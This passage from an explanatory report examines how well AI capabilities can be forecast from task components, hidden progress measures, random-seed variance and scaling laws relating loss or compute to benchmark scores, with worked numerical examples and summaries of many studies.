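Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, built a test directly from Arora and Goyal's idea. It picks k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or a type of logical argument, and asks a model to use all of them in a few sentences on a random topic. The table gives the share of combinations for which GPT-4 gave full marks to the best of three attempts. With GPT-4 as grader, Yu and colleagues tested the Llama models on at most four skills at once.

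| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Yu and colleagues report that scores drop off at two skills for the smallest Llama model and at three for the other two. That fits the direction the theory predicts, but it hardly tests the predicted doubling. All three models had the same training data, whereas in the theory parameters and data grow together. The 13-billion-parameter model also beat the 70-billion one at three and four skills. The results changed when Llama 2 did the grading, since it gave higher marks, particularly to other Llama models.

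GPT-4's scores fall faster as more skills are required than they would if its chance of success on each skill stayed constant. If its score on two skills came from three independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, its score on six should be a little over 50%, but it was 29%. Fitting more skills into a short text seems to make each one harder, so someone who tested the skills separately would have predicted too high a score.

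The theory also implies that models improve fastest on common skills. Yu and colleagues tested this by removing 17 skills that were common in web text, under stricter marking. GPT-4's score fell from 24% to 12% on combinations of five skills and from 19% to 8% on combinations of six. But its scores rose slightly on combinations of two, three and four, so the evidence for this part of the theory is mixed.

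### Forecasting with a known decomposition

A forecaster who has a list of components can learn from small models even if they always fail the whole task. The forecaster measures each component on several small models, extrapolates each curve separately, and multiplies the results. Suppose, again for illustration, that a task needs 30 steps of type A and 20 of type B, and that the error on each type halves with every tenfold rise in compute.

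| Relative compute | Error on A | Error on B | Pass rate on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 20% | 30% | 0.0001% |
| 10 (measured) | 10% | 15% | 0.16% |
| 100 (forecast) | 5% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.5% | 3.75% | 22% |

The second model would most likely fail all 200 of 200 attempts at the whole task. The same number of tests on A and B would show clear progress from the first model to the second, and from those results a forecaster could predict that a model with a hundred times the second model's compute would pass the whole task about one time in five. A real forecast would need more than two measured points per curve.

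Multiplication also magnifies mistakes in predicting a component's error rate, so a range of five percentage points in the error on B can produce a threefold range in the pass rate on the whole task. If the error on B at a relative compute of 100 turned out to be 10% instead of 7.5%, the pass rate would be 2.6% instead of 4.5%, and if it were 5%, the pass rate would be 7.7%.

The components' scores must also measure success in a single attempt. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an example with two subproblems, each with a 50% chance of success. A model given two attempts at each subproblem has a 75% chance of solving each one at least once, and multiplying these chances gives 56%. But the chance that at least one of two attempts solves both subproblems is only 44%, because the 56% includes cases where the subproblems are solved in different attempts.

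### When the components are right and the forecast is wrong

Errors often occur together. A model that misreads a question may get every later step wrong, while on an easy question it may get every step right. Suppose a model's error rate per component averages 3.2%, but is 0.1% on half of the questions and 6.3% on the other half. If each question has 50 components, the model solves 95% of the easy questions and 4% of the hard ones, for an average of 49%. Multiplying the average success rate of 96.8% across all 50 components gives 20%.

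*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that, for two components, the true pass rate differs from the product of their success rates by exactly the covariance of their successes. A forecaster who assumes nothing about how errors are related can only put bounds on the pass rate, and these may be too wide to be useful. According to *Odds Law* (2026), the pass rate can't be higher than that of the weakest component or lower than 1 minus the sum of all the error rates. With 50 components that each have a 1% error rate, the pass rate could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. If each error rate is 3.2%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 97%.

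Errors that tend to occur together can also make the jump more gradual. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) simulated workers whose subskills partly depended on a shared condition, such as fatigue. The more the subskills depended on this condition, the less sharply success rose with ability.

A model may also notice and fix its mistakes. If it has a 10% chance of error on each of 50 components but fixes 70% of those errors in time, the effective error rate is 3% and the pass rate rises from 0.5% to 22%. The tenfold rise in compute in the first example produced about the same gain. Yu and colleagues found that letting a model check its work could make its second answer much better than its first, so they included this step in their test. Measuring each component once would miss this ability, which may improve with scale at its own rate.

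Combining the components can itself be difficult. In one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the training data led the model to draw small triangles instead of small circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues studied 91 simple tasks and predicted how accuracy on combined tasks would change during training by comparing the model's internal activity on different tasks. Their average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model, when they compared against both simple and combined tasks, and about 13 points higher when they compared against simple tasks only. Combined tasks apparently have something in common that can't be detected from their components alone.

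A model may solve a task without using the steps on the forecaster's list. In Liu and colleagues' data, all three cases in which a model learned a combined task before both of its components involved finding the first letter of a word. If a model with an error rate of 3.2% per step finds a 5-step route instead of a 50-step one, its pass rate is 85% instead of 20%. Having several routes also raises the pass rate, but by less if they tend to fail on the same questions. Two routes that each work 20% of the time give a pass rate of 36% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they always fail together.

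## What cannot be predicted when a task's components are unknown

Without a list of components, a forecaster has only the model's results on the whole task, and the model often fails every attempt at the hardest tasks. Suppose a model fails all 1,000 of its attempts and, as before, ten times the compute divides the error on each component by √10. Any of the four tasks below could give that result if solving it requires every component.

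| What the task needs | Pass rate now | Chance of 0 in 1,000 | Pass rate at 10× compute | Pass rate at 100× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 components, each at 20% | 0.03% | 73% | 23% | 66% |
| 50 components, each at 88% | 0.17% | 19% | 14% | 55% |
| 500 components, each at 98% | 0.004% | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| One component that the model lacks at all three scales | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Seeing no successes is some evidence against the task with 50 components, which would usually have produced one or two. But that task would still produce none 19% of the time, which is too often to rule it out. Someone who saw only this result would have no good reason to forecast 14% rather than 4% or 0%.

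When the errors on the components are small, the number of components affects the future pass rate only through the current one. Dividing every error by √10 then divides the logarithm of the pass rate by about √10, so a pass rate of q becomes roughly q^0.316. A pass rate of one in a thousand becomes 11%, one in a million becomes 1.3%, and one in a billion becomes 0.14%. A thousand attempts that all fail imply only that the current rate is probably below 0.3%. More attempts would help somewhat, since 100,000 should yield about 168 successes on the task with 50 components and about 4 on the one with 500. But no number of failures can distinguish a missing component from an extremely rare success.

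Knowing the components avoids much of this difficulty. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) makes this argument for driverless cars. To check that a car fails at most once in a billion trips, testers who treat it as a single unit need on the order of a billion trips. If an accident requires several faults at once, such as the camera and the radar both missing the same vehicle, testers can measure the probability of each fault separately and multiply them. Three nearly independent faults, each with a probability of one in a million, give a bound of about 10⁻¹⁸ on the probability of an accident, which is too small to check directly with road tests.

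A list of components gives a forecaster the same advantage when successes are rare, but again only if the testers know what the components are and have grounds for treating them as nearly independent.

### Four things a forecaster may not know

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster doesn't know how many components a task has, how good the model is at each, whether their list of components is complete, or how the components combine.

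Even if the forecaster learns that the task has 50 components, the forecast still depends on the model's current success rate on each one. At 88% each, the forecast for ten times the compute is 14%, but at 80% each it is only 4%. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts at the whole task wouldn't show which rate is right, because that result would be almost certain at 80% and would still happen about one time in five at 88%. Anyone who can name the components can measure the model's success rate on each, so this gap is the easiest to close.

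An omitted component is harder to deal with because nobody knows to test it. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 50 listed components, which gives a forecast pass rate of 61%. If the task also needs a 51st component, on which the model succeeds 5% of the time, the true rate is 3%, and the forecaster would notice that something was missing. But if the model succeeded only 88% of the time on each listed component, the pass rate would be 0.17% if the list were complete and 0.008% if the task also needed the 51st component. A thousand failures in a row would be likely if the task needed that component but could also happen if it didn't, so the omission could go unnoticed until a later model had mastered the listed components.

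How a task's components combine matters as much as what they are. If a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each of ten components right, and the task requires all ten, its pass rate is 2.8%. If any seven are enough, its pass rate is 65%. A formal proof needs every step to be right, while a business plan may still work with several mistakes. For many tasks, nobody knows how many mistakes an answer can contain and still pass.

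A schoolchild could fill all four gaps for column addition. Experts could probably write down many of the steps in the biological weapons plans that CSET discusses, but they would struggle to show that their list was complete.

### Measuring hidden progress on parity

A forecaster who can't list the components might still find a progress measure, a quantity that improves gradually while the pass rate is still near its minimum. For example, people can define partial credit for addition before any model succeeds. For tasks where it isn't obvious how to give partial credit, researchers have looked for measures inside the network, but the best-known examples come from tasks they already understood.

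*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parity, the problem that Michaud and colleagues later used in their multitask test. The task is to tell whether the number of 1s at a few hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. With 50 bits and 3 hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that has found two of the three positions and ignores the third gets only half its answers right, the same as guessing.

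Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on strings of 10 to 30 bits with 2 to 4 hidden positions. For each combination of settings, at least one learning rate solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. In most configurations, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. For a simplified network with at least three hidden positions, they proved that as the string gets longer, the share of training time spent with an error of 49% or more approaches 100%.

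The networks were making steady progress that their scores didn't show. If they had been searching at random, some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but in a million trials none did. At each training step, the average adjustment to a weight differs slightly between hidden and irrelevant positions. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. In one case they analysed, with n bits and k hidden positions, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), which is 1/n when k is 3. But training amplifies it step by step until the network can distinguish the hidden positions from the rest.

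Barak and colleagues tracked this progress in two main ways. They calculated the Fourier gap during training, and they recorded the largest change in any weight since the start. That change grew during the plateau and distinguished a network that was learning from one training on random noise. Someone could monitor it without knowing the hidden positions, which are needed to calculate the gap. But they chose this measure because their mathematical analysis of parity implied that weight changes would reflect the gap. In a network learning thousands of things from ordinary text, the weights change all the time, so their movement alone wouldn't reveal which ability was developing.

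### Measuring hidden progress on modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had no such theory to start from and worked backwards from a trained network. Their task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

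Someone asked to decompose the task would probably list adding the numbers, comparing the result with 113 and subtracting 113 if necessary. The network did something else. It represented each number as angles on a circle, at five different frequencies, and used trigonometric identities to add the angles. For numbers a and b, its score for a possible answer c was approximately

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

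where k runs over the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the αₖ are fitted constants. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. At other values of c the waves are out of step and partly cancel. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing any of the five frequencies made its answers much worse. A forecaster who had tested smaller networks on carrying and subtracting would have been watching the wrong components.

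Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it may use only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when it may use everything except those frequencies. They then calculated both for earlier stages of the same training run:

| Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
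|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises the examples |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | The trigonometric method forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The network discards what it memorised |

The trigonometric method was thus forming for thousands of passes before the results on unseen pairs showed it. But nobody could have calculated either measure at the time, because both depend on the five frequencies, which came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tracked some quantities that can be calculated during training without knowing those frequencies. One is how strongly the network concentrates on a few frequencies, whichever they are. It rose sharply only in the last phase, so it gave little warning. Another, the sum of the squared weights, fell smoothly while the method was forming, but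 an observer couldn't tell from that alone what the network was learning.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes this order as typical, with researchers first analysing the completed mechanism, then deriving a measure from it and applying that measure to earlier stages of training. The review also reports that researchers used an explanation of grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising to predict two behaviours, which they then confirmed. Understanding one case can therefore help researchers make new predictions, at least for closely related cases.

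Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that even with their measures they could not have predicted when the jump would come. They could not know how low the restricted loss had to fall first. In Barak's comparison with an athlete, they could measure how high the athlete jumped but not the height of the hurdle. Both studies also follow one network through its training, but a developer usually wants to know what a larger network will do.

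### Why unseen steps also matter for learning

Components affect whether a model can learn a task at all, as well as how often it succeeds. Theoretical work on this compares two ways of training. In end-to-end training, the network sees only the problem and the final answer. With intermediate supervision, it also sees the correct result of each step.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) gave networks several small images at a time, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The network had to say whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. It learned quickly when training also supplied the correct slope for each image. When training supplied only the final answer, it learned with one or two images but made no progress with three, even with eight times as many training steps. Each subproblem was easy on its own, but the combined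 task was hard because the training signal was too weak. This signal is how much the adjustments to the network depend on which rule it is supposed to learn. It shrinks exponentially with the number of images, and with three it could already be too small to distinguish from noise.

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports a similar breakdown when further processing stages were stacked on a network that recognised handwritten digits. With one extra stage, accuracy was still nearly 99%. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to classify all the digits; with three, only 1 did, and with four, none did.

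These results show that training can fail without intermediate supervision, but not that adding supervision guarantees success. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves such a guarantee. Its main example is a harder version of parity, in which half of the positions count. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 positions, and a nearly right choice predicts the final answer no better than chance. Wies and colleagues added labels for the parity of the first two hidden positions, then of the next two, and so on, followed by labels that combine these results in pairs until one answer is left. The first label depends on only two positions, and there are 496 possible pairs. Every later combination uses two results already available to the network.

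With these intermediate labels, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input one symbol at a time) provably needs a number of training steps that grows only as a power of the string's length. With the final answer alone, training by full gradient descent provably needs exponentially many. A transformer, which the proof does not cover, easily learned the 32-bit problem with the intermediate labels but had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps without them.

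The general theorem covers every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. A network can learn any of these problems efficiently if the training data contains enough intermediate results. They include problems that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn from final answers alone.

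For a broad class of step-by-step rules, *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of training examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps if the learner sees every step. If it sees only final answers, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Computing time can be a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that for some simple rules, learning from final answers is computationally hard even though learning to predict the next step is easy.

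A task can also be easier than its components. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an artificial family of rules that all give the same final answers after two steps. A learner needs no examples to get those answers right, but it may need many to learn a single step.

These results are hard to apply to a large language model. The negative ones concern networks that start untrained and learn one task from final answers. A language model has read textbooks, worked solutions and commented code, which contain many intermediate steps, and it may already have learned components of a new task from other data. In 2022 Wies and colleagues called language problems with several compounded steps "still practically unlearnable, even by the largest LMs". Models have since learned to solve many of them, so the theory was a poor guide to what larger models would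 learn. Wies and colleagues say it is unclear which tasks need decomposition in practical networks, and they leave open whether a few intermediate results would help as much as a complete set.

A forecaster who doesn't know a task's components also can't check whether the training text contains the task's intermediate steps, because they don't know which steps to look for. A model might learn the task with a feasible amount of compute if the text contains those steps, but ten times the compute might make no difference if it doesn't.

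### When only the random seed changes

Even a complete list of components and a perfect record of the training data might not be enough to predict what a particular model will learn. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Barak and colleagues found that how long a network took to learn parity depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw.

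*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments in which small transformers split into successes and failures at counting and addition. In the addition experiments, networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. Single-layer networks never succeeded, however wide they were. Some highly successful runs suddenly appeared at a depth of three layers, or a width of two attention heads (units that gather information from earlier in the text), though most runs at that size still failed. A researcher who trained one network per size would probably have concluded that the task needed a larger network than it did.

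Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score, based on the loss on the worst digit of each answer. The runs still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they used a shortcut. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained the whole model further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions in the style of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. For the model with 500 million parameters, the results were:

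| Share of exam questions in the training text | Accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | Near 0% in one group, 25% or more in the other |
| Over 20% | Around or above 25% in all runs |

Guessing gives 25%, so the runs near 0% failed to answer in the required format. With 10% exam questions, every run of a model three times larger scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's training loss varied smoothly around a single peak and did not split into two groups as its scores did. Even an exact forecast of that loss would not have predicted which group a run's score would fall into.

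This is weaker evidence than 80 complete training runs would be, since the runs shared most of their starting weights. Much of the difference was also in answer format, a modest ability. But a test set can't measure what a model knows if the model answers in the wrong form, so lacking even a trivial component can keep the whole score at zero.

In another experiment, seeds determined which rule a network learned. Small transformers practised turning statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The practice sentences fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order, but the test sentences distinguished the two. Most networks with three layers got about 70% right. Networks with six layers were more systematic, and most got 100%, but a few got 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

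Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast should give both the chance that a training run acquires the ability and how well the model performs if it does. If 60% of runs would learn a task and then pass it 80% of the time, while the others always fail, the average pass rate is 48%, but no single model would score near that. Nobody knows how often runs of the largest language models split this way, because nobody trains these models enough times to find out.

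### A theorem whose steps nobody could list

Mathematics provides an unusually clear test of Barak's claim, because a finished proof is a complete list of steps and nobody has that list for an open problem. In November 2026, AI models settled VP versus VNP, a question the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979.

The question concerds two numbers that can be computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with plus and minus signs in the determinant and only plus signs in the permanent. The determinant can be computed quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of the table's size n.

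On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that the computation needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. A few hours later, OpenAI released a proof of a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises both results in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both bounds grow faster than any power of n, because n^k equals exp(k·log n) and the bounds raise log n to a power above 1.

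Before then, the best lower bounds, which were the obvious measure of progress, had barely improved. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the best bounds for general circuits dated from 1973 and 1983, and nobody in over forty years had proved a bound for the permanent that grew faster than n² log n. A forecaster who extrapolated that record would have predicted no proof for a long time.

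A list of components would have been just as hard to write. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on the two proofs, reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. A forecaster could have listed general skills, such as knowing the literature and checking algebra, but not the missing techniques. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, so at least two lists would have worked.

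Now that the proofs exist, researchers could split them into lemmas and test which lemmas earlier models can prove. Anthropic's proof comes with 73,000 lines of code that a computer can check step by step, which would make this easier. The test could show how close earlier models had been, and whether one missing idea or many small errors had held them back. But researchers would still have found this measure only after the solution, as with the five frequencies in modular addition.

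Another AI proof from 2026 took a route that an expert had not expected. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes in *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz says the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code". A code is a way of representing information with built-in redundancy. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code. If so, a decomposition built around that code could have been valid without describing how the model would succeed.

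Dated forecasts of an AI proof that VP and VNP differ are hard to find. There is slightly more evidence of what people expected for the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, a headline on ScienceNet, the site that carried 张's article, reported that Anthropic had tried and failed to solve it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that on 19 November someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and was told not to be sure of such things any more. News of the proof came the next morning.

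The hypothesis states that the nontrivial zeros of a function all lie exactly on one line. Mathematicians had known only that each zero is less than 1/2 away from the line, until AI proved that none is more than 3/8 away. People could define this bound in advance as a measure of progress, and it had recently improved. Aaronson was cautious because the bound still couldn't be used to predict a date, since nobody knew whether lowering it from 3/8 to zero would take a month or a century.

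A reader commented under the same post that they had won a penny bet with another reader by predicting a resolution before a set deadline. The bet required only a view about how fast AI was improving at mathematics in general, not a list of steps. The win is weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable, because people who lose such bets have less reason to mention them.

These proofs also can't show what ten times the training compute would have achieved by itself, because companies can also change their training methods and the amount of computation a model uses on each problem when they scale up training.

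P versus NP, the most famous question related to Valiant's, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It is still open. According to 张's article, the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade expects that settling it will take new mathematical methods. Those methods are unknown, so we can't yet test whether a model has them.

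## Forecasting benchmark scores from loss

A forecaster who can't list a task's components can still measure how scores change from small models to larger ones. If scores follow the loss closely, the forecaster can predict the score from a forecast of the loss, without knowing which abilities the test requires. Researchers have had some success with this, mostly for average scores on benchmarks where small models already do better than chance.

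### Two curves in a row

Researchers usually fit two curves, one that predicts a loss from the number of parameters P and training tokens D, and another that predicts accuracy from that loss. To forecast a large model's accuracy, they put its P and D into the first curve and the resulting loss into the second.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast benchmark scores from loss for two open OLMo 2 models, with about 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four different amounts of text. The ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two target models.

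The first curve predicts task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, divided by the text's length in bytes. For example, one question describes a woman trying to bathe a reluctant dog and offers four continuations. The task loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct one. The model gets the question right if that continuation has a lower loss than the three wrong ones.

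For MMLU, the fitted curves are

L = 0.45 + 38.07/P^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

At a high loss, the predicted accuracy is about 26%, close to guessing, and it approaches 100% as the loss falls. For the 7B model, trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75 and the predicted accuracy is about 52%. The model scored about 49%. These constants are rounded. With the exact ones, Bhagia and colleagues' prediction was off by 0.6 percentage points.

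The table gives the errors on all eight tests, in percentage points. "General loss" is the loss on ordinary web text from a collection called C4, used in place of the task loss.

| Test | 7B, task loss | 7B, general loss | 13B, task loss | 13B, general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
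| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

The paper's main claim is that its forecasts are within 2 points on the first four tests, which holds except on HellaSwag, where the error was 2.1 points. That is a good result, because the 13B model used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, more than the hundredfold standard that Anwar and colleagues mention. For a 32B model, which used almost 600 times the compute of that run, the errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

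The success depended on the format of the questions, though. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. Small models guess at random in this format, and only models with at least several billion parameters do better, so the ladder couldn't be used to fit the second curve. Bhagia and colleagues had to use snapshots of the target models instead. The 7B model's accuracy rose sharply on every test at around step 70,000 of its 928,000 training steps. They fitted the curve to snapshots from after this rise, between steps 170,000 and 450,000, and predicted the final MMLU score to within 0.3 points, but almost half of the training was over by then.

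Meta had used a similar two-step method for its Llama 3 models earlier in 2024. Bhagia and colleagues report that Meta's published forecast covered only one test, ARC-Challenge, the test on which their own task-loss forecast had its largest error.

### Which loss to use

General loss had a smaller average error in the table than task loss, which is measured on the test's own answers. This was mainly because task loss did badly on the two ARC tests. Bhagia and colleagues suspect that the web text resembles some of the tests. They still recommend task loss for new subjects, where there may be no such resemblance.

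General loss is less useful for comparing models that different developers trained in different ways. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard tests, including competition mathematics and programming. Ranking the models by their loss on web text gave an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their true order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. A kind of loss measured on worked solutions to the test problems gave 0.33. The correlation rose to 0.81 with a combination of 80 statistics about each model's predictions on those solutions, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most probable predictions.

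So measuring something on the task itself doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Patel and colleagues also needed some models' scores on other tests to learn how to weight the 80 statistics, and a ranking doesn't predict how high the scores will be.

Even the choice of general text for measuring loss can matter. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when they measured the same models' loss on computer code. On HellaSwag, the two groups of models followed the same curve of score against loss with one validation text and different curves with the other.

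Some researchers instead forecast one loss from another, such as the loss on a test's answers from the loss on web text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the relation between such losses depends mainly on the training data. Loss-to-loss prediction avoids the abrupt changes in accuracy. But Patel and colleagues object that it requires a fixed set of answers and does not show whether the task loss tracks performance on the task.

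Averaging the loss may discard information that helps forecast accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a neural network to forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Given the accuracies so far and the probabilities of 256,000 individual tokens, the network missed by an average of 1.99 points over 66 tests. S-shaped curves from average loss to accuracy missed by 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as input. Such curves did about four times worse on models from new families than on repeat runs of familiar ones. In eight of the ten tests with separately reported results, a version of the network that used average loss did worse than one that used no loss. Forecasting a later stage of the same run is easier than forecasting a larger model, so these results are evidence more about what averaging discards than about how far anyone can extrapolate.

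### Forecasting scores directly from compute

Benchmark scores can also be forecast without using the loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding scores. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this average can't include problems that the smaller models never solve.

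Krajewski and colleagues propose a similar law for many tests:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Here C is the training compute, A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each test, and Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. For example, on a test with four answer options per question, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2.

This has the same form as the earlier arithmetic for tasks with many components. If small errors on the components fall as a power of compute, −ln(pass rate) falls in the same way, and the number of components becomes part of A. A forecaster can then work from the current pass rate and its rate of improvement without knowing that number.

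This is only a possible explanation of why the law works. A benchmark averages over questions of different difficulty, and Krajewski and colleagues say they have no explanation for the mechanism. But it suggests that a score above zero is valuable because forecasters can use it in place of the missing list of components.

They tested the law with models of up to 17 billion parameters, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve tests, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version of the law that allows different numbers of tokens per parameter had an average error of 1.8 points on its own held-out runs.

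In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two-step methods. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to small mistakes in the predicted loss, which grow when the second curve converts loss into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues give an extreme example using a different kind of task loss. On PIQA, which has two options per question, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as that loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

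Yet Bhagia and colleagues also tried a one-step formula and found it less reliable than their two-step method. The one-step formula had seven constants, which they fitted to only 16 finished models. Krajewski and colleagues' law has only two constants and was fitted with the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed. The disagreement may therefore have more to do with the number of constants and the amount of data than with whether it helps to predict loss first.

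Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The law holds only for one mixture of training data. When they trained models on C4 alone, it still fitted general-knowledge tests, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They tested the law only on models without post-training.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what the best post-trained models achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six tests and, for each test, fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

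Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to older models and checked them on newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 points of the intended 98%. The check covered only the range of compute that the older models covered, so it shows that the curves held for some months, not that they extend to larger models. Accounting for compute improved the fit to newer models less than one might expect. Averaged over all six tests, the S-shaped curves missed the intended share by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6.

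Mathematics was the clearest exception. The estimated score that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who assumed that the early mathematics curve depended only on model size would have underestimated the final score by about 91 percentage points.

### Why the wrong answers matter

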